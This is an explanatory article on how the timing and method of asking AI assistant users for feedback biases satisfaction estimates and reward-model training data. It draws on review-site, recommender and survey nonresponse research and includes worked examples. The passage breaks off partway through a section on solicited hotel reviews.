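# When Deployed AI Systems Ask Users for Feedback: How the Choice of Moment Shapes Preference Data and Learned Values

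## What is a feedback sampling policy, and why does it matter?

A feedback sampling policy is the rule that determines in which conversations an AI system asks its user for feedback, when it asks, and how often. The request may be a five-star rating, a one-line question about how the session is going, or a choice between two draft answers. Companies that run chatbots and coding assistants (the operators) use the replies to judge how well their products work, and some also use them to train later versions of the model.

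Users rate few of their conversations with AI systems. Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, found thumbs-up or thumbs-down clicks in about 2% of conversations with a coding assistant that Google's own developers use. *What sentiment analysis can't see* (2026) reports 5.55% for customer support. Operators have to extrapolate from the rated conversations to the rest, and how reliable that is depends on how the rated ones were selected. They may have been chosen at random, chosen by a rule that asks for feedback whenever the model is unsure, or rated because the users were irritated, and the same number of thumbs-down clicks means something different in each case.

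The sampling policy matters more when feedback is used for training, because the model learns preferences from users' judgements. It may learn, for example, whether to correct a mistaken user or let the mistake pass, and whether to answer briefly or at length. "Learned values" here means only such preferences between acceptable answers. If the conversations users judge differ from ordinary use, the model may learn different preferences than it would from ordinary conversations.

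### From conversation to data

After a user asks an assistant to repair a spreadsheet formula and tries the answer, several things have to happen before the user's opinion reaches a dataset.

A conversation must first be eligible. Operators exclude some users and some occasions, often for good reasons. Kapa, a company whose question-answering widget sits on other firms' websites, waits at least 30 days before surveying the same person again, according to its *User satisfaction* page. The rule keeps people from being pestered, but it also means that someone who asks 200 questions a month can rate at most one or two of them. Heavy users therefore make up a smaller share of the ratings than of the traffic. In statistical terms, the eligible conversations no longer match the target population, which is all the conversations the operator wants to draw conclusions about.

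The trigger is the condition that makes the system ask for feedback, and the asking probability is the chance that a given conversation is chosen for a request. When the trigger is random chance, the asking probability is a number set in advance. Kapa uses 4% per question, and Anthropic's *Data usage* page for its coding tool Claude Code describes a survey rate that administrators can set anywhere between 0 and 1. Other triggers depend on the conversation, such as the model's uncertainty, disagreement, or signs that the user is unhappy. Researchers who send short questionnaires to people's phones faced the same choice before chatbot developers did. *Effect of experience sampling schedules on response rate and recall accuracy* distinguishes random schedules, fixed intervals, and schedules tied to an event such as unlocking the phone, and notes that there was little evidence on how each may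 bias a study's findings.

The response probability is the chance that a user who is asked for feedback will give it. Feedback given in response to a request is called solicited feedback. Volunteered feedback comes without a request, typically through thumbs buttons that are always on the screen, so the user alone decides which conversations get a rating.

What the system logs limits how the feedback can be used later. Claude Code's session survey stores only the rating, or a click on "Dismiss", and no conversation text unless the user agrees to a separate request. A rating alone can go into an average, but a model can't learn from it because nobody knows which answer it was about. It also helps operators to log the probability of asking. An analyst can then weight each answer by one divided by its chance of having been collected, which statisticians call inverse-probability weighting. This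 fails for conversations that had no chance of being sampled, so some designs set a minimum asking rate, a small probability above zero that applies to every conversation regardless of the trigger.

The last element is how the feedback is used. Anthropic treats its session ratings as a satisfaction metric and rules out training on them. Elsewhere, some applications train future models directly on users' choices, while others use those choices only to compare existing models, according to Lambert's (2026) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

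### Two filters

Two steps on this path do most of the selecting. The operator sets the asking probability and can write it down. The response probability belongs to the user, and the operator can only estimate it, for instance by comparing how many people replied in different groups. A conversation yields an answer with a chance equal to the product:

chance of an answer = asking probability × response probability

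If 4% of conversations get a request and one user in ten replies, then one conversation in 250 produces an answer.

Write *p* for that product, and let *y* be 1 if the user was satisfied and 0 if not. With plenty of conversations, the share of satisfied users among the answers comes out close to

sum of (*p* × *y*) / sum of *p*

where both sums run over all the conversations in the target population. The operator wants something else, the plain average of *y*. The two figures agree when *p* has no relation to *y*. They part company when satisfied and dissatisfied users differ in their chance of ending up in the data, and more answers under the same policy won't close the gap. A larger sample only makes the wrong number look more certain.

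Selection bias is the error that arises when the conversations with feedback differ systematically from the target population. Nonresponse bias is the part of that error caused by differences between people who answer and people who were asked but did not. *What sentiment analysis can't see* describes ordinary differences of this kind in customer support conversations. Customers who left a rating had slightly longer conversations than the rest, used email more, came from slightly smaller accounts and wrote in a somewhat more positive tone. None of these differences was large, but the ratings also bunched at the top of the scale. Only 355 were low, so the operator had the least information about the customers it had served worst.

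The filters affect each other. An operator who chooses when to ask also influences who replies, since a request in the middle of a tense debugging session probably meets a less patient user than one at the end. Silence doesn't show whether a user was satisfied, so it is a mistake to read an ignored pop-up as a mild complaint or as mild approval. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) makes the same point about behavioural signals, such as whether a user copies an answer. It notes that a satisfied user may not copy a response, and that some kinds of response prompt such actions more readily than others.

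Whether a skewed sample can be repaired depends on why ratings are missing. Rubin distinguished three cases in 1976, and *Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR* explains them with a weighing scale. If the scale's batteries run flat and it loses some readings by chance, the lost readings resemble the rest, and the data are "missing completely at random". If the scale fails more often on a soft surface than on a hard one, the data are "missing at random", as long as somebody recorded the surface and the failures on each surface are due to chance. The name is confusing because the losses follow a known pattern. If the scale fails more often under heavy objects, the data are "missing not at random". This is the bad case because the lost readings differ from the recorded ones in weight, which is what the scale was meant to measure. The same problem occurs in opinion polls when people with weaker opinions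 respond less often.

User feedback can fall into any of these classes. An operator who asks for ratings after 10% of coding conversations and 2% of cooking conversations gets ratings that are missing at random, provided the log records the topic and, within each topic, how users feel doesn't affect whether they reply. If annoyed programmers reply more often than contented ones, the ratings are missing not at random, because the chance of observing a rating depends on the rating itself, even after accounting for topic. The collected ratings look much the same in both cases, so an analyst needs outside information to tell them apart.

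Microsoft's *Pattern 15B* (2021, last revised October 2023), a page of advice for product designers, recommends that a system occasionally ask about selected outputs when a permanent feedback button would be impractical or dangerous (in a car, say), or when the operator needs to hear about one feature or from one group of users. It advises designers to decide how often to ask, and whether to ask everyone or groups of users in rotation. The pitfalls it lists include two kinds of bias. The way the system chooses when and whom to ask may introduce "undesired bias in the data". There is also reporting bias, which occurs when users with moderate views do not respond, and which no asking schedule removes by itself. Microsoft suggests that operators who find reporting bias add other sources of data, but the page offers no method for finding it, which is harder than adding data.

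### Ratings, choices and the reward model

Users mostly give feedback on AI responses by rating one response with a thumbs up or down, or by choosing between two responses to the same prompt shown side by side. A side-by-side choice only shows which response the user preferred; as Lambert points out, both may be right or both wrong. A system can wait to see how the user reacts to a response before deciding whether to ask for a rating. A side-by-side choice requires a second response, so the system must decide to ask before the user has reacted to either one.

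Side-by-side choices are the usual raw material for a reward model, a model trained on human judgements to score responses. Engineers typically take a language model and replace its final layer with one that puts out a single number, the score *r*. To connect scores with choices they use the Bradley–Terry model, the standard model of pairwise choices:

P(A over B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B))

Here P(A over B) is the probability that a person prefers response A to response B, and sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give a 50% chance that the person prefers A, a one-point lead for A gives about 73%, and a two-point lead gives about 88%. Only the difference between scores matters, so adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the probabilities, and a score of 3 has no meaning by itself.

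*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a statistical survey that shares its title with Lambert's book, gives a real example of a pair of replies. A user asked who the president of South Africa was. One model replied "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions change and that the user should check a recent source. The user preferred the second reply. Training on such a pair lowers a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the user's choice. If the reward model scores the Ramaphosa reply two points higher, the penalty is about 0.13. If it scores that reply two points lower, the penalty is about 2.13, and training pushes the two scores towards the opposite order. The training procedure minimises the average penalty over all collected pairs.

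The feedback sampling policy affects that average through the comparison distribution, which is how often each prompt and pair of responses appears in the preference data, regardless of which response won. A policy that asks for feedback often on code and seldom on health weights the average toward code.

The winning reply in the South African pair was more accurate, but also longer and more cautious, and one choice cannot show which of these qualities the user liked. Finding out requires other pairs, such as two accurate replies of different lengths. Liu and colleagues note that if the score is a weighted sum of a response's features, fitting the reward model amounts to a logistic regression on the differences between the two responses' features, and the data can determine only the weights of features that differ between the two responses. If a policy never collects pairs that differ in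 how openly the assistant admits doubt, for example, the data contain no evidence about the value of admitting doubt, however many pairs there are.

Once a reward model exists, engineers adjust the assistant so that its responses score higher. They usually add a penalty for straying far from its earlier behaviour, because the scores only approximate what people want. Direct preference optimisation skips the separate reward model and adjusts the assistant itself, raising the probability of chosen responses relative to rejected ones, measured against a fixed reference copy of the model. It uses the same pairs and, as Lambert stresses, still fits a Bradley–Terry reward implicitly, so the way those pairs were collected still affects the result.

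### Measuring, training and finding failures

Operators use feedback to measure quality, train models and find failures to fix. Microsoft lists the first two uses. Nam and colleagues describe the third, proposing that software flag strongly worded messages so that engineers can find unexpected failures without searching the logs by hand. These uses need different samples, so a single stream of ratings won't suit all three.

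An experiment in *EgoVeil* (2026) shows how finding a system's errors can conflict with measuring how often it errs. The system makes privacy decisions about video from wearable cameras and occasionally asks the user to confirm one. It chooses which decisions to ask about using the reward margin, which is roughly how far the favoured action outscores its rival. The experiment compared this rule with random selection at the same number of requests. When requests covered 5% of decisions, 39.64% of the decisions the rule picked would otherwise have been wrong, compared with 15.94% of those picked at random. The rule therefore found about two and a half times as many errors, but its sample greatly overstates the system's error rate if taken at face value. The true rate is near 16%, as random selection showed at every request rate in the experiment.

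Measuring satisfaction requires that every conversation in the target population have a known chance of selection and that people answer whether or not they are pleased. A thousand answers from a fair sample are enough to estimate a satisfaction rate of around 80% to within two or three percentage points, and the text of the conversation is optional.

Feedback used for training has other requirements. It must include the text, and the responses being compared must differ enough for the model to learn from the choice. To illustrate how noisy such choices can be, Lambert shows a pair of responses ChatGPT once gave him that were very close in content. A representative sample may also be the wrong one to train on. If questions about medication are rare, the sample will contain too few of them for the reward model to learn what a good answer looks like, and an operator may reasonably collect extra.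 Engineers also prefer comparisons between responses from the current family of models, because different models write differently. A fair sample from last year still describes last year's model correctly, but it is less useful for training.

Of the uses of feedback, finding failures depends least on a fair sample, because a single well-documented case can be enough to fix a bug, however common it is. But complaints reveal only the failures that users notice. Nam and colleagues observe that a developer may be frustrated by a correct answer they do not understand, or pleased with a plausible one that is subtly wrong. A search that starts from complaints will miss the second kind of answer because the users who received it were satisfied.

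It is easy to mix up these jobs. Suppose a team looking for bugs adds a feedback request after every conversation in which the user sounds annoyed, while a dashboard still computes average satisfaction from all ratings. The average drops that week even though the product hasn't got worse, and a manager who doesn't know about the new trigger may well roll back a good model.

### An invented assistant

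No real operator knows the true satisfaction of all its users, so none can say exactly how far a policy's results are from it. The example below gets around this by using made-up numbers.

An assistant has 100,000 conversations a week. Of these, 80,000 are routine, such as rewording an email, and 90% of those satisfy the user. The other 20,000 are hard, such as tracking down an error in a long program, and only 50% of those satisfy the user. A conversation counts as satisfying if the user would say so when asked, assuming they were willing to answer honestly.

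| Kind of conversation | Per week | Satisfied | Dissatisfied |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Routine | 80,000 | 72,000 | 8,000 |
| Hard | 20,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| All | 100,000 | 82,000 | 18,000 |

True satisfaction is therefore 82%, and an operator who wants to measure quality should arrive at that figure. Hard conversations are a fifth of the traffic but account for more than half of the dissatisfied users (10,000 of 18,000). An engineer looking for failures has good reason to ask for feedback in hard conversations, where five in ten users are dissatisfied, compared with one in ten in routine conversations. The operator can't see the two right-hand columns and has to infer them from the users who were asked and replied.

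## What do ratings show when users give them unprompted?

The simplest way to collect feedback on the invented assistant is to put thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under every reply and never ask users for a rating. This is still a feedback sampling policy, but the operator has no asking probability to log.

Suppose satisfied users rate their conversations 1% of the time and dissatisfied users 4%. In a week, the 82,000 satisfying conversations produce 820 thumbs up and the 18,000 others produce 720 thumbs down. Only 53% of the 1,540 ratings are positive, although 82% of the conversations were satisfying.

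The error is easiest to follow in odds, meaning the number of satisfied users for each dissatisfied one:

odds among the ratings = true odds × (pressing rate of satisfied users / pressing rate of dissatisfied users)

The true odds of satisfaction are about 4.6 to 1. Satisfied users press the button a quarter as often as dissatisfied users, so the odds among the ratings fall to about 1.1 to 1. The size of this distortion depends only on the ratio of the two pressing rates. If a brighter button made everyone press ten times as often, the operator would have 15,400 ratings, and 53% of them would still be positive.

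| Kind of conversation | Thumbs up | Thumbs down | Apparent satisfaction | True satisfaction |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Routine | 720 | 320 | 69% | 90% |
| Hard | 100 | 400 | 20% | 50% |
| All | 820 | 720 | 53% | 82% |

Both levels are badly wrong, but the ratings still rank routine conversations above hard ones because the same factor of one quarter applies to both rows. Comparisons over time are reliable only while that factor stays constant. If a redesign makes the thumbs-down button slightly more tedious to use, and dissatisfied users press it 3% of the time instead of 4%, apparent satisfaction rises from 53% to 60% even though actual satisfaction hasn't changed.

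### Why people with strong opinions rate more often

Online reviews are the best-studied kind of volunteered rating. For *The Extreme Distribution of Online Reviews*, Schoenmueller, Netzer and Stahl (2018) collected more than 280 million reviews from 25 platforms. Across platforms, they found many reviews at the top of the scale, a smaller group at the bottom and few in between. The strength of this pattern varied with how selective customers were about what they reviewed. The study attributes the pattern mainly to people being more likely to write a review after an extreme experience. Columbia Business School, where Netzer teaches, passed on the advice that shoppers should look at the number of reviews more than at the scores.

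Another possible explanation is that extreme experiences are more common, in which case the reviews would be accurate. A third is that people with middling experiences may mean to write a review but forget, while those who stayed at a dreadful hotel remember. Brandes, Godes and Mayzlin (2019) proposed this third explanation, which they call attrition, in *What Drives Extremity Bias in Online Reviews?* and built a small model to test it against the other two.

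In the model, each customer who has not yet written a review does so in a given period with probability *r*. Those who don't write drop out of the pool of potential reviewers with probability *φ*. If *N* customers start out, the expected number of reviews in period *t* is

N × r × [(1 − r)(1 − φ)]^(t − 1)

Each explanation changes one variable. A stronger motive to write after extreme experiences raises their *r*, more frequent extreme experiences raise their *N*, and attrition lowers *φ*. Attrition alone can make extreme reviews more common than moderate ones. If two groups start at the same size and each member has a 1% chance of writing a review each day, but 10% of the extreme group and 30% of the moderate group drop out daily, the groups write equally many reviews on the first day. On the fifth day, there are 2.7 extreme reviews for every moderate one.

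A reminder email helps tell the explanations apart because it brings back people who have dropped out. If most of them had moderate experiences, the share of extreme reviews should fall. If a stronger motive were the only cause, the share should rise slightly. Brandes and colleagues say that more frequent extreme experiences would also lead to a relative increase, but in their model that increase is in the number of extra reviews, and the share stays the same. A fall in the share would therefore count against both the stronger motive and the more frequent extreme experiences as explanations.

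In a test between June and September 2017, a large European travel platform randomly assigned customers who had not yet reviewed their hotel to get a first reminder one, two, five or nine days after the trip. The final data covered 189,842 bookings and 35,238 reviews on a six-point scale. Scores of 1, 2, 3 and 6, which the researchers counted as extreme, made up 54% of reviews.

On the first day after the trip, 61% of reviews from customers who had received no email were extreme, compared with 55% from those who had just received one. In five comparisons covering other days, the share was five to eight percentage points lower with the email, although the result for day five alone was statistically weak. Each comparison used reviews written the same number of days after travel, so fading memories can't explain the difference. These figures count a 3 as extreme, which is debatable, but with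 3s counted as moderate, the first-day shares were still 53% without the email and 48% with it.

Reviews became less extreme at both ends of the scale. In most comparisons the two changes cancelled out in the average rating, so an operator who watched only the average would have missed them.

The experiment is good evidence that forgetting matters and that frequent extreme experiences don't fully explain the ratings. It is weaker evidence against motive, because the email also made reviewing easier by linking to the review form, and less effort could draw in people with lukewarm opinions even if nobody had forgotten anything. Brandes and colleagues describe an Airbnb experiment in which reminders with a $25 coupon produced less extreme reviews than reminders without one, which suggests that motive plays a part. They accept that their design doesn't rule out a contribution from either rival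 explanation.

### Songs people chose and songs they were given

Review sites have no record of what customers who left no review thought. *Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption* (Marlin, Zemel and colleagues, 2012; first presented in 2007) reports a study that came closer to measuring this, because it collected ratings from the same listeners in two ways. Listeners to LaunchCast, Yahoo! Music's internet radio service, could give the current song one to five stars whenever they liked. In August and September 2006, participants also rated ten songs drawn at random from a list of 1,000. For 5,400 of them, the researchers could compare those ratings with at least ten that the same person had volunteered earlier.

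Four-star and five-star ratings were many times rarer among the assigned songs than among the songs listeners chose to rate. *Towards Reliable Recommender Systems for Rating Data* (2024) later looked at the 2,361 listeners who appear in both sets of ratings and found that, for assigned songs, the higher the rating, the less common it was.

With both sets of ratings, Marlin and colleagues could estimate the chance that an opinion ends up in the data, given what the opinion is, which operators almost never know. For each star value, the researchers divided the share of all listener–song pairs that had a volunteered rating of that value by the share of assigned songs that got that value.

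| Listener's opinion of the song | Chance that a volunteered rating exists |
|---|---:|
| 1 star | 1.4% |
| 2 stars | 1.1% |
| 3 stars | 2.7% |
| 4 stars | 6.3% |
| 5 stars | 22.5% |

Five-star opinions were about sixteen times as likely as one-star opinions to be recorded. Ratings were therefore missing not at random, and they were skewed in the opposite direction from the invented assistant's.

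Listeners described their own rating habits rather differently. When asked how often they rate a song they hear, 94% said "very often" for songs they love, 78% for songs they hate and 37% for songs they feel neutral about. This fits the review research, in which strong opinions are over-represented at both ends, but the gap between love and hate is far too small to produce a sixteenfold difference. Much of the rest probably comes from which songs listeners heard, since they could steer their station towards music they liked. An AI operator studying the conversations that took place doesn't have to account for tasks users never brought, so the sixteenfold figure likely overstates the bias that comes only from users choosing which conversations to rate.

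The study has its own selection problem, because the researchers assigned songs at random but listeners chose to join by clicking a link in the player. However, in about 1,700 cases the same person had rated the same song in both settings, and the two ratings agreed well, so people were evidently not just stricter when answering a survey.

Testing a model on volunteered ratings can hide this kind of skew. In *Collaborative Prediction and Ranking with Non-Random Missing Data*, Marlin and Zemel (2009) trained several models on volunteered ratings. A simple model that ignored how listeners selected songs was best at predicting ratings for songs they had chosen to rate, but two models that allowed for this selection did better on randomly assigned songs. An operator who tests only on more volunteered ratings could therefore choose a model that does worse on randomly assigned songs.

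### Thumbs buttons in AI products

Few operators publish how often people use the rating buttons. Nam and colleagues found ratings on about 200 of some 36,000 turns, or 0.6%, in the logs of Google's internal coding assistant. Those ratings came from about 120 conversations, so some users rated more than one turn in the same conversation. All the users were professional developers who had made more than ten requests in nine weeks, and the rate among the general public could be quite different.

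Companies more often report the share of ratings that are thumbs up without reporting how often users press either button. Search Engine Roundtable, a trade site, reported Microsoft's statement that 71% of users were giving answers a thumbs up when its AI-assisted Bing search was new. The odds formula shows that this figure is consistent with very different levels of satisfaction. True satisfaction would have been about 91% if dissatisfied users were four times as likely to press a button as satisfied ones, but about 38% if satisfied users were four times as likely to press.

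No chatbot operator appears to have published how often satisfied and dissatisfied users press the rating buttons, and it is uncertain which group presses them more. In typed messages, complaints are more common than praise. Nam and colleagues found negative wording in about 7% of turns and positive wording in about 1%. They suggest that users often have to say what is wrong to get a better answer, whereas praise gets them nothing. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) reports positive feedback in 1.25% of user messages and notes that users often end the conversation once they are satisfied. This resembles the dropping out that Brandes and colleagues found, except that here the satisfied users leave. But typing a complaint helps a user finish the task, and pressing thumbs-down usually doesn't, so complaints may not outnumber praise in button ratings.

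*Working with AI* (Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), a study by Microsoft researchers, examined US conversations with Bing Copilot from January to September 2024. The researchers drew about 100,000 at random from all conversations and another 100,000 from those with at least one thumbs rating. They did most of their analysis on the first sample because they feared strong selection bias in the second. They don't report what share of all conversations had a rating, so that figure isn't public for this much larger product either.

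The thumbs data did show which tasks went well, with writing, explaining and communicating rated above image generation and data analysis. Tomlinson and colleagues checked this by having a language model judge whether Copilot had completed the user's task. Across types of work, the completion rates it found had a correlation above 0.75 with the share of thumbs up. We would expect this if dissatisfied users were over-represented or under-represented to a similar degree in every task, which would make the share of thumbs up wrong for each task but leave the ranking of tasks roughly intact. The check is loose, though, because on other conversations the same language model agreed poorly with human assessors, who also agreed poorly with each other.

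### Who presses, and what the buttons let them say

For *Constraining Participation*, Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024) surveyed 526 ChatGPT users in May 2023, recruited through social media, AI forums and a paid survey site. About three-quarters had used the thumbs buttons, and just over half of those said they did so at least about half the times they used ChatGPT. The much lower rate in Google's logs, 2% of conversations, suggests that the survey reached unusually keen users, that people overestimate how often they press the buttons, or both. Cooper and Zafiroglu say their sample represents neither ChatGPT users in general nor those who give feedback, whose numbers are not public.

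In the sample, daily users were somewhat more likely than others to have used the thumbs-up or thumbs-down buttons, and people with earlier experience of AI tools were more likely to have written comments. Both associations were weak. Of the 78 respondents who had used none of the feedback features, about a third said they hadn't known about them, which was the most common reason given. The lack of feedback from this third was therefore unrelated to the quality of the answers.

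Cooper and Zafiroglu also examined what ChatGPT's interface made easy or impossible. Clicking a thumb opened a comment window with tick-boxes based on whether the answer was helpful, honest and harmless. By May 2024, a thumbs-down brought up a list of complaint categories instead. Only 29% of respondents had ever written a comment. Users could not change a rating after sending it, so someone who approved a spreadsheet formula and later found that it gave wrong totals could not withdraw the approval. Groups of users could not respond together, and people who were affected by ChatGPT but didn't use it could not respond at all.

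Among the 152 people who had written comments, the most common motive was to contribute to AI development. Raising a social or ethical concern was the least common of the motives listed, even though OpenAI had explicitly asked for reports of harmful answers when it launched the product. Cooper and Zafiroglu attribute this gap to the design of the feedback features. That is plausible, but harmful answers may also be rarer than wrong ones, and a survey of people who all used the same interface can't distinguish between these explanations. The cause matters somewhat because OpenAI has used feedback from these buttons, together with other data, in training.

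Ratings can lose more information when the operator stores few details with them. GitLab's *Phase 1 DAP User Feedback*, a plan for the software company's coding assistant, adds two fields to each chat record, the thumbs up or down and the time. From those fields alone, an analyst couldn't tell whether a user gave a thumbs down because the answer was rude or because it was wrong. Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software, asks for a reason after the thumb, but employers can switch the buttons off, which excludes everyone at those firms from the ratings.

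Thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons also can't record a middling opinion. Brandes and colleagues note that extreme distributions were considerably less common on review sites with 10-point or 20-point scales than on those with five stars. With thumbs, a user who found an answer passable must choose up, down or no rating. The shortage of middle scores that reveals self-selection in star ratings therefore can't appear in thumbs data, however strong the self-selection is.

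### The users who don't vote

The French government collects volunteered feedback through its website compar:IA, an arena where people put a question to two anonymous AI models and say which answer they prefer. Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues (2026) report in *compar:IA* that the site received more than 600,000 prompts and 250,000 votes between October 2024 and February 2026. About 89% of the prompts were in French. The team publishes most of this data, after removing the roughly 5% of conversations that seem to contain personal information.

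Users vote far more often on compar:IA than they press thumbs elsewhere. A snapshot hosted by Mozilla Data Collective lists about 379,000 conversations and 127,000 votes on whole conversations, or about one vote for every three. The share with some kind of feedback should be higher, because the site counts reactions to single messages separately. These votes are somewhat less spontaneous than a thumbs rating, because people go to an arena to compare models and compar:IA invites them to state a preference after the conversation. Giving feedback also brings a small reward, since the site reveals which models wrote the answers only after the user has done so.

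Termignon and colleagues acknowledge that their volunteer participants skew towards people already interested in AI or digital tools, and that outreach through schools and universities adds to the skew. Because the team may publish any prompt, users are often reluctant to enter confidential or work-related questions. The site requires no account and collects no demographic information, which protects privacy and makes it easy to join. But without demographic data, nobody can reweight the votes by age, profession or education to match the wider public.

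Termignon and colleagues report almost nothing about the people who read two answers and left without voting. Those users may have found the answers equally good, got what they came for or lost interest. The published conversations include those without a vote, so a researcher could check whether they differ from the rest in topic or length. Termignon and colleagues don't make this comparison. It would help show which conversations go unrated, but not which answer the users who didn't vote preferred.

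## Does asking a random sample of users remove the bias?

Asking a random sample of users removes only the bias that comes from choosing whom to ask. Users still decide whether to answer, and if that decision depends on how satisfied they are, the answers will be skewed.

Suppose the operator of the invented assistant picks 2,000 of the week's conversations at random and asks the user in each whether the conversation was satisfying. On average, 1,640 of these users are satisfied and 360 are dissatisfied, which matches the 82% satisfaction rate in the full traffic. If 10% of the satisfied users and 20% of the dissatisfied users reply, the operator receives 164 positive and 72 negative answers, and measured satisfaction is 164 / 236, or 69.5%.

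That estimate is closer to the truth than the 53% from volunteered ratings, but only because the example assumes that asking users narrows the gap in response rates. Dissatisfied users were four times as likely as satisfied ones to volunteer a rating, but only twice as likely to answer a request. If they had also been four times as likely to answer a request, asking at random would have produced 53% too.

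The usual margin of error does not account for this bias. With 236 answers, it is about six percentage points either way, so the operator would report a range of roughly 64% to 75%, which excludes the true figure.

### The nonresponse formula

With *a* for the asking probability and *ρ* for the response probability, the earlier formula for the share of satisfied users among the answers becomes

sum of (a × ρ × y) / sum of (a × ρ)

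where *y* is again 1 for a satisfied user and 0 for a dissatisfied one. When every conversation has the same asking probability, *a* cancels, and the first filter has no effect on the result. What remains, after dividing top and bottom by the number of conversations, is

mean of (ρ × y) / mean of ρ

The covariance of *ρ* and *y* measures whether they rise and fall together. It equals the mean of (*ρ* × *y*) minus the mean of *ρ* times the mean of *y*. Substituting this into the fraction gives the true mean of *y* plus an error:

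bias = covariance of ρ and y / mean of ρ

In the example, the mean response probability is 0.82 × 0.10 + 0.18 × 0.20 = 0.118. The mean of *ρ* × *y* is 0.82 × 0.10 = 0.082, because only satisfied users contribute. The covariance is 0.082 − 0.118 × 0.82 = −0.01476, and dividing it by 0.118 gives a bias of −0.125. Subtracting 12.5 points from 82% gives 69.5%, the same result as counting the answers.

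*Nonresponse Bias* (Koch and Blohm, 2016), a guide for survey researchers, gives both this formula and an older one, in which the bias is the nonresponse rate multiplied by the difference between respondents and nonrespondents. The older formula gives the same result here. Of the users asked, 88.2% do not answer, and 83.7% of those are satisfied, compared with 69.5% of those who answer, so the bias is 0.882 × (69.5 − 83.7), or −12.5 points. The older formula divides people into fixed groups of respondents and nonrespondents, while the newer one assumes that everyone has some chance of responding, which depends on the topic, the length of the questionnaire and other features of the survey. The newer formula suits requests inside software better, since the same person may answer on a quiet afternoon and dismiss the question an hour before a deadline.

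Koch and Blohm describe two ways in which a covariance can arise. The thing the survey measures may itself affect whether people respond. For example, people who read badly may not answer a written questionnaire about literacy. A third factor may also affect both, as when interest in politics makes people more likely to vote and to answer an election survey. Both can happen when an AI system asks for feedback. Annoyance may prompt a user to reply, which would push measured satisfaction down. Time pressure may lead a user to write a careless prompt, get a poor answer and ignore the pop-up, which would push measured satisfaction up.

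The formula also shows why a higher response rate need not help. The table applies different response probabilities to the same random draw.

| Satisfied users who reply | Dissatisfied users who reply | Overall response rate | Measured satisfaction |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 5% | 5% | 5.0% | 82.0% |
| 10% | 20% | 11.8% | 69.5% |
| 20% | 40% | 23.6% | 69.5% |
| 20% | 30% | 21.8% | 75.2% |
| 10% | 30% | 13.6% | 60.3% |

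The estimate is correct at the lowest response rate, and doubling both groups' rates doesn't change the error. A prompt that appealed only to people with a complaint would raise the response rate but increase the error.

### Random draws of what?

The asking probability cancels only if it is the same for every unit the operator cares about, and a random rule can fail to meet that condition. Kapa's 4% chance applies to each question, so the chance of at least one request is about 12% in a conversation of three questions (1 − 0.96³) and about 34% in a conversation of ten.

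Suppose the invented assistant worked this way, with three questions in each routine conversation, ten in each hard one and at most one request per conversation. Hard conversations, which make up 20% of the traffic, would receive 42% of the requests. Even if every user replied, measured satisfaction would be 73%. The operator can correct this because the log contains each conversation's length and the chance of a request, which follows from that length. But "we ask at random" in a company's report could mean sampling questions, conversations or users, and each measures something different. Sampling users gives someone with one conversation a month the same weight as someone with a hundred.

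### What surveys show about low response rates

Operators probably can't judge how biased their feedback is by how many users reply. Survey researchers have long treated the response rate as a measure of quality. But in 2008 Groves and Peytcheva compiled 59 specialised studies that had some way of measuring nonresponse bias, and found very little correlation between the bias and the nonresponse rate, according to *Nonresponse Bias* (2013), a chapter of the National Research Council's report on falling response rates in social surveys.

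One reason is that bias varies between questions in the same survey. Koch and Blohm cite a meta-analysis by Groves in which much of the variation in bias was between estimates from the same survey. For example, people who decline an interview may differ greatly from respondents in how much free time they have but hardly at all in which car they drive.

Comparisons of quick and thorough surveys fit this account. The Pew Research Center ran a five-day survey with a 25% response rate and a longer, more rigorous one with a 50% rate. The results were statistically indistinguishable in 77 of 84 comparisons and differed by four to eight percentage points in the other seven. Koch and Blohm report a similar result from Germany, where a supplementary study with a 63% response rate differed on only a few variables from a main survey with a 40% rate. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because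 half of the people Pew tried to reach for the longer survey still didn't take part, and their absence could have biased both surveys in the same way.

In other cases nonresponse seriously biased the results. A Belgian health survey with a 61% response rate gave an estimate of poor health 19% lower than that of the census, which 96.5% of people answered. In the United States, people who volunteer are also more willing to answer surveys. As response rates fell, volunteers probably became increasingly over-represented, so surveys did not show the decline in volunteering that other measures of community life would suggest. The National Research Council notes that this difference in willingness persists within demographic groups, so the usual reweighting by age, sex and so on can't remove the bias.

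A request for a satisfaction rating looks more like the volunteering case than like Pew's. Pew's respondents agreed to an interview covering dozens of subjects, and few can have cared about every one. A pop-up asks about one thing, and the user's opinion of that thing is an obvious reason to answer or not. The finding that response rates predict bias poorly is therefore little reassurance to an operator with a 5% response rate, who can't tell from the rate alone whether the result is wrong.

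Pressing reluctant people to respond can make survey data worse. In a 2010 study of two large US household surveys, Fricker and Tourangeau estimated how likely each participant had been to refuse and compared this with signs of careless answering, such as skipped questions, rounded numbers and contradictory answers. For some variables, data quality fell as the likelihood of refusal rose. They concluded that efforts to reduce nonresponse can lead to poorer data because the people those efforts bring in answer less carefully. The National Research Council also cites evidence that extraordinary efforts to win over reluctant people may increase the bias of some estimates.

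### What happens to reviews when companies ask for them

The invented example assumes that users respond differently when the system asks. Data from hotel reviews can be used to check whether this happens. Karaman (2021), in *Online Review Solicitations Reduce Extremity Bias in Online Review Distributions*, used data from a group of more than 4,000 hotels that emailed guests a private satisfaction survey and published reviews on its own website. From 2014 the group asked a random sample of about a quarter of the guests who finished the survey to post a review as well. The others could still find the website and write one. Everyone in the study had already given a private score out of ten, so Karaman could compare the scores of guests who posted with those of guests who didn't.

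The study covers 389,789 survey takers, and the group asked 96,646 of them. Karaman's estimates imply roughly these chances of posting a review at three points on the private scale.

| Private score | Posts without a request | Posts after a request |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1 out of 10 | 1.5% | 59% |
| 7 out of 10 | 0.2% | 37% |
| 10 out of 10 | 0.6% | 60% |

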